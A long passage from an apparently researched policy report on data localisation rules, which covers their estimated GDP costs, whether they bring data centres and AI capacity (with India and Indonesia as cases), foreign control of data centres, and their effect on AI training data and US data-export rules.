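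The scoring weakens this result as evidence about localisation. It combines rules on sending data abroad with rules on using data at home. It also draws on an ECIPE database that includes a policy if it burdens online business more than offline, treats foreign firms differently or is "disproportionately burdensome". A rule that the compilers thought reasonable could be left out, so the study partly tests how much harm is done by rules that free-trade economists already consider harmful. ITIF (2021), a report by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank that receives funding from technology companies, used an index of the same type. The report linked tighter restrictions to a 2.9% fall in productivity across the economy and named China, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa among the countries affected.

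### How a rule becomes a loss of GDP

The most recent economy-wide estimates come from a 2025 OECD and WTO simulation, which calculates the effect of a legal rule on GDP in four steps.

1. Economists estimate how trade between countries changes with an OECD index of restrictions on digital trade. A country that moves from allowing transfers with safeguards to requiring case-by-case permission goes up by 0.04 on this index. That has the same effect on exports as a cost increase of 23% for some business services, 12% for data services and 1.6% for computer equipment.
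2. They add the effect of trust, since customers may buy more from a foreign firm if the law protects their data. Here they go back to the 85 questionnaires. Firms thought that open safeguards, such as contracts that they write themselves, would raise their data management costs by 9.5% and their sales by 13.5%. The economists use the ratio between such answers to convert changes in trade costs into changes in what customers are willing to pay.
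3. For localisation rules, they add the cost of buying data services at home, also from the questionnaire. Because data management is a small part of most firms' spending, a local-storage rule raises total costs by only 0.02% in the food industry and 0.39% in machinery.
4. They feed all this into the WTO's model of the world economy, which uses trade data from 2017. In the model, only the most productive firms can afford to export. When exporting costs more, some firms stop, their foreign customers turn to more expensive suppliers, and industries that relied on the imported services produce less. GDP falls until supply and demand balance again.

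The results depend mostly on how far the rules restrict transfers.

| If all countries ... | World exports | World GDP |
|---|---|---|
| allowed transfers with safeguards | +3.6% | +1.8% |
| dropped all rules on transfers | −2.1% | −0.9% |
| restricted transfers to rival blocs | −1.8% | −0.9% |
| allowed transfers only case by case | −8.5% | −4.5% |
| removed their localisation rules | +0.3% | +0.2% |
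| required storage at home and banned transfers in finance, telecoms and computing services | −1.0% | −0.6% |
| required storage at home and banned transfers in every industry | −8.5% | −4.6% |

The gap between a closed world and one that is open with safeguards is therefore about six percentage points of GDP. Openness with safeguards does better than openness with no rules because of the trust effect in step 2. In the closed world, trade costs rise by 6.9% and customers' willingness to pay falls by 3.5%, both of which lower GDP.

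Requiring a local copy of data in every industry would barely change world GDP. The OECD/WTO summary says GDP would fall by less than 0.1%, but the detailed results show a rise of 0.04%. GDP rises in those results because countries with stricter rules would relax them, and the gains from doing so outweigh the small cost to other countries.

Poor countries would gain most from openness with safeguards. GDP would rise by about 5% in low-income countries and 4.3% in lower-middle-income ones, compared with 0.5% in rich ones. Many poor countries now have either no privacy law, which puts off foreign customers, or very strict rules. Removing existing localisation rules would raise GDP in low-income countries by just over 1%. In the closed world, rich countries would lose more GDP than the poorest (5.3% against 2.5%) because they would both face higher trade costs and lose customers' trust. Many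 of the poorest already have strict rules that raise trade costs, or no rules to create trust. South-East Asia would lose about 11%, the most of any region.

ECIPE's *The Costs of Data Localisation* (2014) used a simulation to estimate that laws recently proposed or enacted at the time would cost Viet Nam 1.7% of GDP, China 1.1%, Indonesia 0.5%, the EU and South Korea 0.4% each, Brazil 0.2% and India 0.1%. But ECIPE described these as the losses from localisation together with strict privacy and security laws, so they don't show how much a government would save by dropping localisation and keeping its privacy law.

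### How far to trust the estimates

Most of the evidence comes from organisations or firms that already favoured free data flows before measuring the costs. The firms that answered the OECD and WTO questionnaire must comply with the rules. Japan's government, which has promoted "data free flow with trust" since 2019, fully funded Del Giovane and colleagues' paper. The numbers could still be right, and the trust benefits that make safeguards look better than deregulation come from the same questionnaire. But these interests are a reason to give more weight to published prices and metered cloud use than to firms' expectations.

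Another weakness is that none of these studies compares firms before and after a localisation law, the way Demirer and colleagues did for the GDPR. If payment companies shared their accounts, researchers could try this with India's payments rule, which had a clear start date and covered a single industry.

Critics of localisation also sometimes wrongly apply the 4.5% loss to existing laws. That estimate is for a scenario in which every country restricts transfers of all its data, whereas most existing localisation laws cover one industry or one type of record. Nguyen-Quoc, in *How to regulate cross-border data without creating barriers to growth*, a recent article for the consultancy Oxford Economics, rightly presents it as an extreme. The OECD and WTO's estimate for the laws countries actually have is 0.18% of world GDP, or $1.80 for every $1,000 of income.

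The model also leaves out economies of scale and network effects, so the true cost could be higher or lower than it estimates. Economies of scale make a large cloud network cheaper than many small ones, and including them would probably raise the estimated cost of dividing the market. Network effects improve a service as more people use it, and supporters of industrial policy argue that a protected local firm could grow through these and economies of scale. The OECD and WTO economists acknowledge this gap. Their data also predate generative AI, which has since made moving data more valuable to many firms.

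The economists' largest omission is what governments hope to gain. They assume that localisation rules do not themselves increase trust, partly because where data are stored need not affect how well they are protected. Only 15% of firms in the questionnaire expected any benefit, worth about 3% of sales. 43% did not believe that local storage improves privacy or security, and according to the OECD 54% did not believe that it leads to more domestic innovation. Firms can reasonably judge the effect on their own sales, but they are poorly placed to judge whether a state should worry about foreign intelligence agencies reading its tax files.

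The evidence on whether localisation improves security is mixed. Companies told Del Giovane and colleagues that attackers can strike from anywhere, that keeping all copies in one country exposes them to the same disaster, and that limits on sharing data make fraud and attacks harder to detect. The Institute of International Finance, a bankers' association, has estimated that strict localisation could halve the performance of fraud models. Ukraine is the clearest example of the danger. Its law required government data to stay on servers in the country, but less than three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 the government allowed agencies to move public registers to clouds abroad, and American companies helped move them. Still, a government that fears a foreign state's courts or spies more than its missiles could reasonably choose to keep its data at home.

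A government can still use the estimates to judge whether its aims are worth the cost. If localisation costs just over 1% of GDP, as the model estimates, a low-income country with a GDP of $10 billion would lose about $100 million a year. Its government could compare that sum with the cost of other ways to protect the same records, such as encrypting them with keys that only its own agencies hold.

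## Do localisation rules build AI capacity in the countries that adopt them?

Localisation rules can bring data centres to countries that already have many customers, plentiful electricity and good internet connections. They seem to bring none to smaller economies. No published study appears to show that a rule brought the AI chips, skills, models or firms that are supposed to follow.

Supporters of localisation expect it to build AI capacity in stages. Firms that must store data in the country rent space in local data centres. As data centres multiply, some install the chips that AI needs, and engineers learn by running them. Local firms then use the chips, engineers and data to build and sell models. But a country could get the data centres without the rest, much as Indonesia got nickel smelters without a comparable battery industry.

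Most countries would start far behind. According to World Bank figures published in November 2025, high-income countries had 77% of the world's co-location capacity (data centre space that firms rent for their own servers) as of June that year. Upper-middle-income countries had 18%, lower-middle-income countries 5% and low-income countries less than 0.1%. High-income countries, with 17% of the world's people, account for an even larger share of notable AI models (87%) and AI start-ups (86%), and attract 91% of venture capital.

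### Do the rules bring data centres?

The best evidence comes from *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography* (Kässi and Lehdonvirta, 2026). Kässi and Lehdonvirta counted new data centres in 158 countries from 2010 to 2024 and scored each country's general privacy law from 0 (no rules on sending personal data abroad) to 6 (official permission required for every transfer). By 2024, 71 countries had adopted a law at least as strict as the GDPR, which scores 4. They compared how many data centres opened in these countries before and after the law, using countries without such a law as the benchmark.

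| Countries | New data centres a year before the law | Change after the law |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 | +0.7, but could be zero |
| Industries closer to consumers | 4.0 | +1.3 |
| Industries further from consumers | 2.2 | +0.1, but could be zero |
| Larger economies | 4.8 | +1.0, on weaker evidence |
| Smaller economies | 0.04 | 0.0 |

The clearest increase, about a third, came in countries whose industries sell mostly to consumers, as shops and banks do, and so handle a lot of personal data. In the smaller economies, the average country opened one data centre every 25 years before the law, and the law did not change that rate. But the database misses many small and government-run data centres, so it may understate what these countries built.

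Several checks support the result. Before the laws, data centre openings followed similar trends in both groups of countries. Cryptocurrency-mining centres, which hold no personal data, did not increase in number afterwards, so a general building boom is an unlikely explanation. The increase was also larger where laws were stricter. But the evidence for consumer-facing countries weakens when Kässi and Lehdonvirta correct for making six comparisons (p = 0.18), and is strong again only when they also limit the influence of extreme values (p = 0.001). They also cannot rule out that governments passed other digital policies at the same time.

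The study also measures localisation only loosely. Most of the laws it covers set conditions on transfers, as the GDPR does, and it leaves out rules for single industries. India, for example, scores only 1 despite its central bank's strict rule on payment data. Nobody seems to have isolated the effect of a localisation rule on data centres, let alone on AI.

Kässi and Lehdonvirta's model of firms' choices explains how a rule can bring data centres and still hold back AI. A firm can buy computing abroad at a price pR or at home at a higher price pL. The rule forces it to do a share ω of its computing at home, so it pays an average price of:

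p = pR + ω(pL − pR)

In the model, the amount of computing that firms buy is proportional to p^(−1/(1−α)), where p is the price and α measures how slowly the benefit of extra computing diminishes. If α is 0.5, doubling the price cuts purchases to a quarter. Suppose firms buy 100 units abroad at $1 each, computing at home costs $1.50 a unit, and a new rule requires firms to buy 40% of their computing at home. The average price rises to $1.20, and firms buy 69 units, 31% less than before, with 28 of them from local data centres. If computing at home costs $3 a unit, firms buy 31 units, 12 of them from local data centres.

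AI developers are among these firms, and need more computing than most. In a market too small to justify a data centre, firms subject to the rule have no local facility to use. Kässi and Lehdonvirta found that, after a localisation law, data centre openings rose more in countries that generate more electricity, as the model predicts if abundant power makes local computing cheaper.

The International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for private investment, treats localisation as a secondary influence on data centre investment. *Risks and Opportunities in Data Center and AI Investment in Emerging Markets* (Aykut, Jung and colleagues, 2026) lists what draws investors: reliable electricity, fibre networks, land and permits, finance, large customers and predictable rules, particularly on data governance and cross-border data flows. It adds that data-residency requirements can encourage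 local hosting. A strict rule might therefore attract some investors, but one that is vague or changes often could put others off.

Nearly 3,000 data centres have opened in emerging and developing economies since 2000, more than half of them in the past few years. Investment in them rose from about $6 billion in 2015 to a peak of $31 billion in 2024. Malaysia, India and Brazil have attracted the most foreign investment among these economies. Viet Nam has strict localisation rules, but they can do little for a company that needs a constant supply of electricity, because the country had power shortages in 2023 and its transmission grid is weak.

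### From data centres to AI firms

A data centre built to store records may be no use for AI. AI chips use much more power and give off more heat than ordinary servers, so they need stronger electrical connections and better cooling. According to Aykut and colleagues, localisation laws force companies to build storage in the country, but training large models remains concentrated where power is abundant, which leaves most developing countries little opportunity. Inference, or running trained models, is a better prospect because models have to run near users to answer them quickly. It is already the main source of data centre demand in Asia and Latin America.

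Localisation rules do not automatically build skills. Most data centre jobs are in construction and end when the building opens. Engineers who can manage clusters of AI chips are often scarce in developing countries, and requiring local data storage does not train more of them. In high-income countries 66% of people have basic digital skills, but in low-income countries the share is below 5%. Some cloud companies pay for training. Microsoft promised to train 840,000 people in Indonesia alongside its 2024 investment there, though mostly in using AI, which is usually as far as such programmes go.

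China is the strongest example for supporters of localisation. It has had strict rules since 2017, its own companies built most of its data centres, and firms around the world now use its open-weight models. But it has a huge market and had blocked many foreign platforms years before 2017, so the effect of the data rules is hard to isolate. *The Short-Run Effects of the Cybersecurity Law on Venture Capital Investment* (Liu, Sengstschmid and Dou, 2024) compared investments before and after the 2017 law, using less affected investments as a control group, and found a large early fall in venture capital. The law also imposed security duties, which may account for some of the fall, and China's AI firms have since recovered.

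### India

India is the most encouraging case among developing countries. Its payment-data rule took effect in October 2018, and the central bank, the RBI, enforced it. According to *India's Ban on 'System Providers'* (Bhatia, 2021), the RBI stopped American Express and Diners Club from adding customers in 2021, and then Mastercard, which had about a third of the card market. The RBI lifted the last of these bans in 2022.

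India's data centre capacity rose from 375 megawatts in 2020 to more than 1,500 in 2025, according to *India's Data Centre Capacity Quadruples to 1,500 MW, Fuels Digital Boom*, a news report on technology ministry figures. The report credits the payment rule and government policy. The Reserve Bank of India's *Green Data Centres* also names localisation as a reason to build more capacity. In Systemiq's *Scaling India's Data Centre Ecosystem* (2026), people in the industry named localisation as a main driver, along with demand for cloud services and AI.

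The payment records need very little space, though. If Indians make 300 billion payments a year and each record takes up 10 kilobytes, a year's records come to 3 petabytes, which fit on 150 large hard drives. Ten copies would need 1,500 drives, which draw roughly 15 kilowatts, or 0.001% of India's data centre capacity. The rule could have had a bigger effect if firms also moved the servers that process payments, or if cloud companies built in India because they expected wider rules. But India's 1.4 billion people, fast-growing internet use and cheap labour would have attracted data centres anyway.

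India still has only 2–3% of the world's data centre capacity, though it produces about a fifth of the world's data, according to KPMG's *India data centre opportunity* (2026). The government has since turned to a more direct incentive. Its 2026 budget proposed a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign companies that serve the world from Indian data centres. These companies would have to sell to Indian customers through a domestic reseller, as the Takshashila Institution's *Union Budget Proposes Tax Holiday for Global Cloud Services* (2026) explains. The tax holiday would reward companies for bringing other countries' data to India, which works only if those countries let the data leave.

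The Indian government also pays for AI computing through the IndiaAI Mission. The start-up Sarvam AI received the programme's largest single subsidy, ₹98.68 crore (about $12 million), to use 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months. In return, the state gets a share in the company, according to Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open-Source IndiaAI Mission's Foundational LLMs*. The government later put its total support at ₹246.72 crore in the Press Information Bureau's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026).

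With this help, Sarvam trained two language models from scratch in India and released their weights. The larger, Sarvam 105B, was trained on 12 trillion tokens. Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* lists the training material as code, general web pages, specialised knowledge, mathematics and text in several languages, including a lot of synthetic data. A developer in California could have gathered the same kinds of material, and India's localisation rules do not cover any of them.

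Sarvam's models are respectable but not leading. *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026), by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, gave the larger model 18 points on an index that combines many tests. An American open-weight model of similar size, gpt-oss-120B, scored 33. Sarvam's models may do better in Indian languages. Sarvam 105B won about 90% of comparisons with other models in a test covering 22 languages, but Sarvam wrote the test and used a Google model as the judge, so an independent test would be more convincing.

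Sarvam's revenue also rose from ₹1.5 crore to ₹45.1 crore (about $5 million) in a year, and the company has raised about $349 million, according to *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?* (Dhruvaraj, 2026). Sarvam's models answer calls in ten languages for Aadhaar, India's national identity system. But ChatGPT had 330 million monthly users in India by May 2026, and Indians spent more on it in one quarter than Sarvam earned in a year.

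Localisation may have helped Sarvam most in finding customers. The Aadhaar authority runs Sarvam's software on its own premises, an arrangement that suits suppliers willing to install their models there. On 16 November 2026 Sarvam launched Token Factory, a service that runs open-weight models on chips in India, so a bank can use AI without sending its data abroad. *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that six of the eight models on offer were Chinese and only one was Sarvam's, and defends this as a way to pay for research on better Indian models. A rule that keeps data in India can therefore create business for an Indian company that runs models, even if other companies made them.

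India's success with AI so far owes more to subsidies, investors and its large market than to localisation. The payment rule may have set a precedent that led companies to invest in India partly because they expect stricter rules, but this would be hard to test.

### Indonesia

Indonesia has tried to keep both its ore and its data in the country, but has had less success with data. It has several localisation rules, including one that requires public bodies to process their data domestically. Indonesia has gained data centres, and Aykut and colleagues name it, with China and Malaysia, as a leader in building them in Asia.

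Indonesia has been less successful than Malaysia in attracting the companies that build AI infrastructure. Aykut and colleagues list recently announced investments in Malaysia of $2 billion by Google, $2.2 billion by Microsoft and $6.2 billion by Amazon, plus a $4.3 billion project by Nvidia and the Malaysian company YTL. For Indonesia they list only $1.7 billion, from Microsoft. The list is a selection and some of the sums cover many years, but the gap is large given that Indonesia has about eight times as many people. Aykut and colleagues attribute Malaysia's appeal partly to its energy planning and to an office that speeds up permits.

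Indonesians use foreign AI heavily. The World Bank found that Indonesia was one of the four middle-income countries with the most ChatGPT traffic in mid-2025. Local companies have adapted foreign models more than they have built their own. The best-known Indonesian model, Sahabat-AI, is based on open-weight models from Meta and Google. The telecoms company Indosat and the technology group GoTo launched it in 2024.

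Estimates of the economic gain are also small. Investment in AI and cloud computing, including its knock-on effects, contributes less than 1% of GDP in Indonesia and Viet Nam, compared with 3–4% in Singapore, Australia, Japan and South Korea. Those four countries are much richer, so the gap does not show that localisation held Indonesia back, but Indonesia's rules have not been enough to close it. ITIF's *The Cost of Data Localization Policies* (2022), which covers Indonesia and four other Asian economies, advises governments to concentrate on the basics of adopting digital technology rather than localisation. ITIF opposes localisation in general, but its advice here is close to the World Bank's.

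Indonesia may soon be unable to adopt stricter rules for companies if its trade agreement with the United States takes effect. It will also gain less from data centres if they increase its coal use, as its smelters did. Forecasters expect emissions from Indonesian data centres to be several times higher by 2030.

### Who controls a data centre?

A government can send inspectors into any data centre on its territory, but a foreign company that runs the centre also has to obey its home government. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) studied 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies ran 18% of the projects but 48% of them by value, and 56% by value of those meant for AI. Chinese companies ran 5% by value. Outside China, companies from the host country ran only 11%.

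The American share could be higher, since Richardson and colleagues could not identify the operator of 36% of the projects by value. They found projects by searching public reports, which contain little about secretive countries such as China, and used money as a measure of computing power. The finding is still striking, because they searched for projects that governments had promoted as a way to depend less on others. American firms were the only identified operators, by value, in 26 countries and Chinese firms in eight. The Chinese firms worked mainly in Africa and South Asia, including Ghana, Zambia and Bangladesh.

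The main American law on this is the CLOUD Act of 2018, which Congress passed after Microsoft refused to give prosecutors emails stored in Ireland. The act requires a provider under American jurisdiction to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever they are. An American prosecutor investigating a fraud could therefore obtain the files that an Indonesian company stores with Amazon in Jakarta by serving Amazon with a warrant from an American judge, without needing approval from an Indonesian court.

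Amazon could ask the judge to cancel the warrant because complying would break Indonesian law. The act has a special procedure for such conflicts, but only for countries that have signed an agreement with the United States, such as the United Kingdom. Otherwise, judges weigh the two countries' interests under older rules. A localisation law gives Indonesia a claim to the data without ending the American one, and Amazon may have to break one country's law to obey the other's.

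Critics of the act sometimes overlook its limits. American agencies need a legal order for particular data, so they cannot browse foreign servers. The act also does not require a company to be able to decrypt files, so if a customer encrypts its files and keeps the keys, Amazon can hand over only scrambled text. Customer-held keys protect stored files better than requests to an AI model, because a model normally has to read a request in plain text to answer it. A domestic operator offers more protection if it does little business in the United States.

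*Sovereign AI* (2025) points out that American companies design most advanced AI chips, so even a country with its own data centres is vulnerable to interruptions in supply. Sarvam has about 2,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and wants 10,000. If the US government blocked further sales, Sarvam's existing chips in India would keep working, but it could not get the rest or replace any that failed.

### Who gains inside the country?

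Domestic cloud companies and other local firms that already store their data at home have the most to gain. In 2018 Indian payment firms welcomed the RBI's rule because it gave them a head start while foreign competitors moved their systems, according to *The negatives of data localisation* (Ramachandran, 2018). The ban on Mastercard gave its rivals a chance to sign up its prospective customers, but one of those rivals was Visa, another American company, so only part of the gain stayed in India.

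Small firms that buy cloud services are more likely to lose, since they pay more for hosting and have less bargaining power. Medine's *Data Localization* (2024), a paper for the Center for Global Development, calls localisation a "tax" on the poor. Small firms could recover some of the loss if the government gave them cheap access to the new computing power, but India has mostly not done so. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan's *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* cites an analysis of 304 approvals for subsidised computing up to October 2026. Companies building large models got about 83% of the money, while researchers, students and fellows got 0.8%, and one award was for ₹18.

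Citizens gain if local storage lets their courts and regulators protect them. A bank supervisor in Mumbai can demand payment records that a firm stores in India and punish the firm if it refuses. If the records were stored abroad, the supervisor might have to ask another country for help, which can take months.

The same ease of access is dangerous where courts are weak. When the police want messages stored abroad, a foreign judge may first check whether the request is lawful. If the servers and their staff are in the country, the police can seize the machines or threaten the staff. For this reason, *User Privacy or Cyber Sovereignty?* (Shahbaz, Funk and Hackl, 2020), a report for Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors democracy, examines what localisation means for human rights.

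In 2018, Apple moved the iCloud accounts of its mainland Chinese users to a state-backed company's data centres to comply with China's Cybersecurity Law. It also began to store the encryption keys to those accounts in China. Chinese authorities previously had to go through American courts to get access to the accounts, but could now use Chinese law.

AI makes access to locally stored data more valuable to a government, because software can search millions of messages that officials would not have time to read. An ordinary person may have more to fear from their own police than from a foreign prosecutor, so keeping data at home protects people only as well as the country's own laws do. A dissident may be safer if her messages are stored abroad, in Dublin for example, while a citizen of a country with strong courts may reasonably prefer a server at home.

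### Adapting other countries' models

The World Bank advises most developing countries to "adopt, adapt, then advance". This means using existing AI first, then adjusting open-weight models to their own languages and needs, and trying to build advanced models only later, if at all. The World Bank's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the full edition of its *World Development Report*, argues that adapting AI costs far less than building it from scratch. The Bank also favours "small AI", meaning cheap applications that run on everyday devices, such as tools that help doctors analyse health data. These applications don't require a large data centre or a localisation rule.

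India's scores support this advice. A company that downloaded gpt-oss-120B in 2026 got a stronger general model than the one Sarvam built with public money. Sarvam also followed the Bank's sequence, adapting a model from the French company Mistral before training its own from scratch.

Critics reply that countries that adapt models still depend on the countries that build them. Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of Sarvam, warned in November 2026 that reliance on foreign models could make India a "digital colony" (Business Standard, *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony*, 2026). His company had begun offering Chinese models the day before. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so the greater danger is that India would not get future models. The Bank itself finds that the open share of notable new models has fallen steadily since 2020.

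Adapting a model also leaves some of its weaknesses in place. A model designed mainly for English may split a sentence in Odia, a language of eastern India, into many more tokens than the same sentence in English, so users pay more and wait longer for an answer. Sarvam designed its own method of splitting text to handle all 22 of India's officially listed languages, which is much easier to do before training than afterwards.

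This is a good reason for a large country to pay for at least one model of its own, and for smaller countries that share a language to build one together. The case for subsidising chips and collecting text in neglected languages is therefore stronger than the case for localisation. Having its own model would not free a country from foreign suppliers, however. Sarvam, for example, trained its models on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia is now one of its investors.

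## Do localisation rules fragment the training of AI models?

Localisation rules have so far fragmented the training of AI models only slightly. They keep some health, payment and government records away from foreign developers, but language models learn mostly from the public web, which the rules rarely reach. China and the United States both restrict some exports of data, yet Chinese developers still buy training data from American companies. People whose illnesses or languages hardly appear in the remaining data have the most to lose.

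"Fragmentation" can mean that models get worse because data are missing, that models from different countries give contradictory answers, or that governments stop their rivals from buying data. These problems can occur separately. For example, a French model could make errors on Indian scans and still give the same answers as an Indian model about history and politics.

### Who loses when data are missing

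Localisation rules mainly deprive foreign developers of the records that organisations hold about people. *Internationally Fragmented Data Could Lead to Geopolitically Antagonistic AI* (2026), a brief by Hung Tran for the Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, reports that India's digital health programme has issued 830 million health IDs and linked 780 million medical records. An Indian scheme for sharing financial data with customers' consent covers 2.2 billion bank accounts. Indian companies use payment data to train systems that score credit and detect fraud, so a rule that kept all these records in India would change who can train AI on them but would not stop their use in AI altogether.

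No published study seems to have measured how much worse a model became because of a particular localisation law. The nearest evidence comes from models that lacked certain people's data for other reasons.

In 2022 the dermatologist Roxana Daneshjou and colleagues used several hundred photographs of patients with a wide range of skin tones to test AI systems that diagnose skin conditions. The systems scored 27–36% lower than in their developers' own tests and did worst on dark skin and uncommon diseases. Further training on the new photographs closed the performance gap between light and dark skin.

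A few hundred well-chosen images can matter more to the people in them than millions of others. A localisation rule that stopped a hospital from sending such a set abroad could harm its patients. If the system were open-weight, the hospital could avoid most of that harm by having its own staff do the extra training.

Average scores hide this kind of loss. Suppose a diagnostic model is wrong for 10% of patients in every country, and 2% of its patients live in a country whose scans the developer can no longer get. If the error rate there doubles to 20%, the average across all patients rises only to 10.2%. The developer might not notice, or might not think the loss worth fixing.

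**Languages.** In 2022, OpenAI researchers found that the number of hours of training speech in each language accounted for about 83% of the variation in error rates across languages for their speech recogniser, Whisper (with both quantities on logarithmic scales). Text models also perform unevenly across languages. On MMLU-ProX, a 2025 test that puts identical questions to models in many languages, some models that got over 70% right in English got only about 40% right in languages such as Swahili. Newer models are stronger overall but still tend to do worse in Swahili than in English.

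This gap probably has more to do with a shortage of digital material than with localisation. Few people have published much text in small languages, and what exists is often on paper or in radio archives that nobody has digitised. Localisation rules could still widen the gap if they cover call-centre recordings, court transcripts and clinical notes, which may be among the largest collections of such a language.

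Tran worries that developing countries must use foreign models that are "not adequately based on their national data". The complaint is fair, but keeping the data at home makes the problem worse unless the country can train or adapt models itself. Localisation can also deprive fraud models of useful data. A bankers' association estimated that strict localisation could halve their performance. The association has an interest in the answer, but if a thief uses the same stolen card in Mumbai and Dubai, each country's data does show only part of the pattern.

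### Do separate data produce models that disagree?

Tran argues that localisation rules could fragment the training of AI models, and that this would be dangerous. He starts from the different motives behind countries' rules. The European Union mainly wants to protect privacy and China to control information, while the United States has no general federal privacy law and now regards fact-checking as censorship. He expects these rules to produce distinct and possibly contradictory bodies of data over time, and models trained on them to give conflicting answers. As officials, businesses and the public came to rely on those answers, people in different countries would trust each other less, and a commander using a biased system might even escalate a conflict by mistake.

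He does not think a single worldwide collection would solve the problem, because it would contain countries' contradictory claims, and cleaning the data cannot remove differences that governments put there on purpose. This part of his argument is weaker, because a model that has read both the Chinese and the Taiwanese account of a dispute can report that they disagree, which it could not do after reading only one.

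The brief does not measure any models. It also treats localisation and censorship as parts of one process, although they affect different developers. China's localisation rules limit what data leaves the country. They do not stop a developer in Hangzhou from training on American computer code or English scientific papers, so they cannot explain a Chinese model's answers about Chinese politics. Censorship can explain those answers, because it determines what people publish in China and what a chatbot may answer.

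Chinese and Western models differ on politics. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated four times as many misleading official Chinese narratives as the American models it tested. The political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to chatbots from China and elsewhere, and found that the Chinese ones refused to answer far more often. They refused more often in both Chinese and English. If missing training data were the only cause, one would expect the gap to shrink in English, where sources are more varied.

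In early 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's open-weight model R1 on about 40,000 prompts covering some 300 topics that China censors. Perplexity reported that the new version answered freely and reasoned about as well as before. The retraining was tiny compared with the original training, so R1 had probably already learned much of the censored material and then learned to avoid it. But the prompts will also have supplied some facts, so the result does not prove that nothing was missing from the original training.

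Chinese content rules cover both the training data and the output of AI models. Generative AI must not produce content that violates the country's "core socialist values", and a national standards committee sets out how to test for this. Under the committee's 2024 standard, developers should also reject any source of training data in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. Content rules can therefore produce the separate body of data that Tran fears, and could do so even if China repealed every localisation law.

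The two countries' training data also overlap in ways that Tran does not discuss. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China reported in November that American firms were helping to supply training data for Chinese models, and that Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect American models' outputs and copy their abilities. The Republican chairmen who wrote the report want tougher measures against China. But if they are right, Chinese and American models have learned from much of the same material.

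The models cross borders as well. The committees examined how the American companies Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor were adopting Chinese models. An open-weight model can pass through several products under new names, so an American customer may get answers from a Chinese model without knowing it. This differs from the future Tran imagines, in which each country consults its own AI and distrusts the others'.

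Part of Tran's worry remains justified. A government could require its ministries to use only models trained on approved national texts, and those models would probably reproduce the government's view of its neighbours. His military example depends less on data rules, because armed forces keep their own data secret with or without a localisation law.

### American limits on exporting data

The United States campaigns against other countries' restrictions on data flows, but it now has a substantial restriction itself. The Department of Justice issued the final rule, *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), on 8 January 2025. Most of it took effect on 8 April, and duties to audit certain transactions and investigate the parties to them followed on 6 October.

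The rule covers six kinds of personal data: genetic and similar biological data, biometric data such as fingerprints, precise locations, health records, financial records, and linked identifying details such as account numbers. A transaction counts only if it exceeds a certain size, which is 10,000 Americans for health data, or if it involves data related to the US government. The Department of Justice's FAQ, *Data Security Program* (2025), lists the countries of concern as China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. The rule also applies to companies based in those countries or at least half owned by them, and to people who mainly live there.

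The rule bans some transactions, such as selling health records to a Chinese company. It allows others, such as hiring a Chinese supplier who would handle the records, if the American firm follows set security measures. It mostly leaves alone transactions within the United States and with other countries, though a firm that sells data to a buyer in, say, Brazil must take steps to stop the buyer from reselling them to China. The rule does not cover data coming into the United States, and it exempts "expressive materials", which include most of the films, books and articles a developer might want.

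*Prohibited data-brokerage transactions* (2025), in the US Code of Federal Regulations, gives an example in which the American subsidiary of a company from a country of concern trains a chatbot on Americans' health data and sells subscriptions worldwide, including to its parent company. The chatbot can reproduce some of the health records when prompted in a certain way. The subsidiary never hands over the data set, but the sale is illegal because the subsidiary knew or should have known that customers could use the chatbot to get the records. Selling access to a trained model can therefore count as exporting the data it can reproduce.

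The rule seems to have done little so far. Lee Licata, who helped to run the programme at the Justice Department, wrote in August 2026 that it had "largely remained inert" since the department published its guidance in April 2025. *Closing the Front Door* (Licata, 2026) reports that the administration's 2027 budget request contains no money for the programme, although the department had estimated that it needed only about $15 million a year. Licata wants the programme to survive, but the lack of money for it in the budget request is on record.

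Licata also describes how easy the data are to buy. In 2023 researchers at Duke University, posing as foreign buyers, bought records on nearly 30,000 American service members for 12 to 32 cents each. In filings to California covering 2025, 33 data brokers said they had sold or shared data with buyers linked to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Some of these transfers may have happened before the rule took effect or involved data it does not cover.

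In September 2026, the legal writer Ibrahim Dagher argued that the US government has concentrated on keeping advanced chips from China and ignored training data, which Chinese developers also need. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) explains that web pages are no longer enough to train a leading model, so companies such as Surge AI and Mercor pay specialists to write tasks and build simulated workplaces in which a model practises and gets feedback. He argues that the government could use existing law to stop American companies from selling these to Chinese laboratories. The Justice Department's rule would not stop most of these sales, because material such as programming exercises does not contain people's health or bank records.

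China's six biggest AI developers pay American data-labelling firms roughly $500 million a year, according to a Forbes estimate repeated in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. The figure is third-hand, because two entrepreneurs told Forbes they had heard it from executives at the Chinese companies Tencent and ByteDance. The research firm SemiAnalysis believes that Surge AI's simulated workplaces did much to improve models from the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai.

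Mercor has published a result that suggests how much such material can help. Its specialists wrote 1,928 tasks and used them to train an open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family. On a separate set of 480 tasks, the model's first-attempt success rate rose from 16% to 27%. Mercor sells this service, so it had an incentive to publish a good result. Still, the training set was tiny compared with a web crawl, which is why a government might see these data as worth withholding when ordinary text is not.

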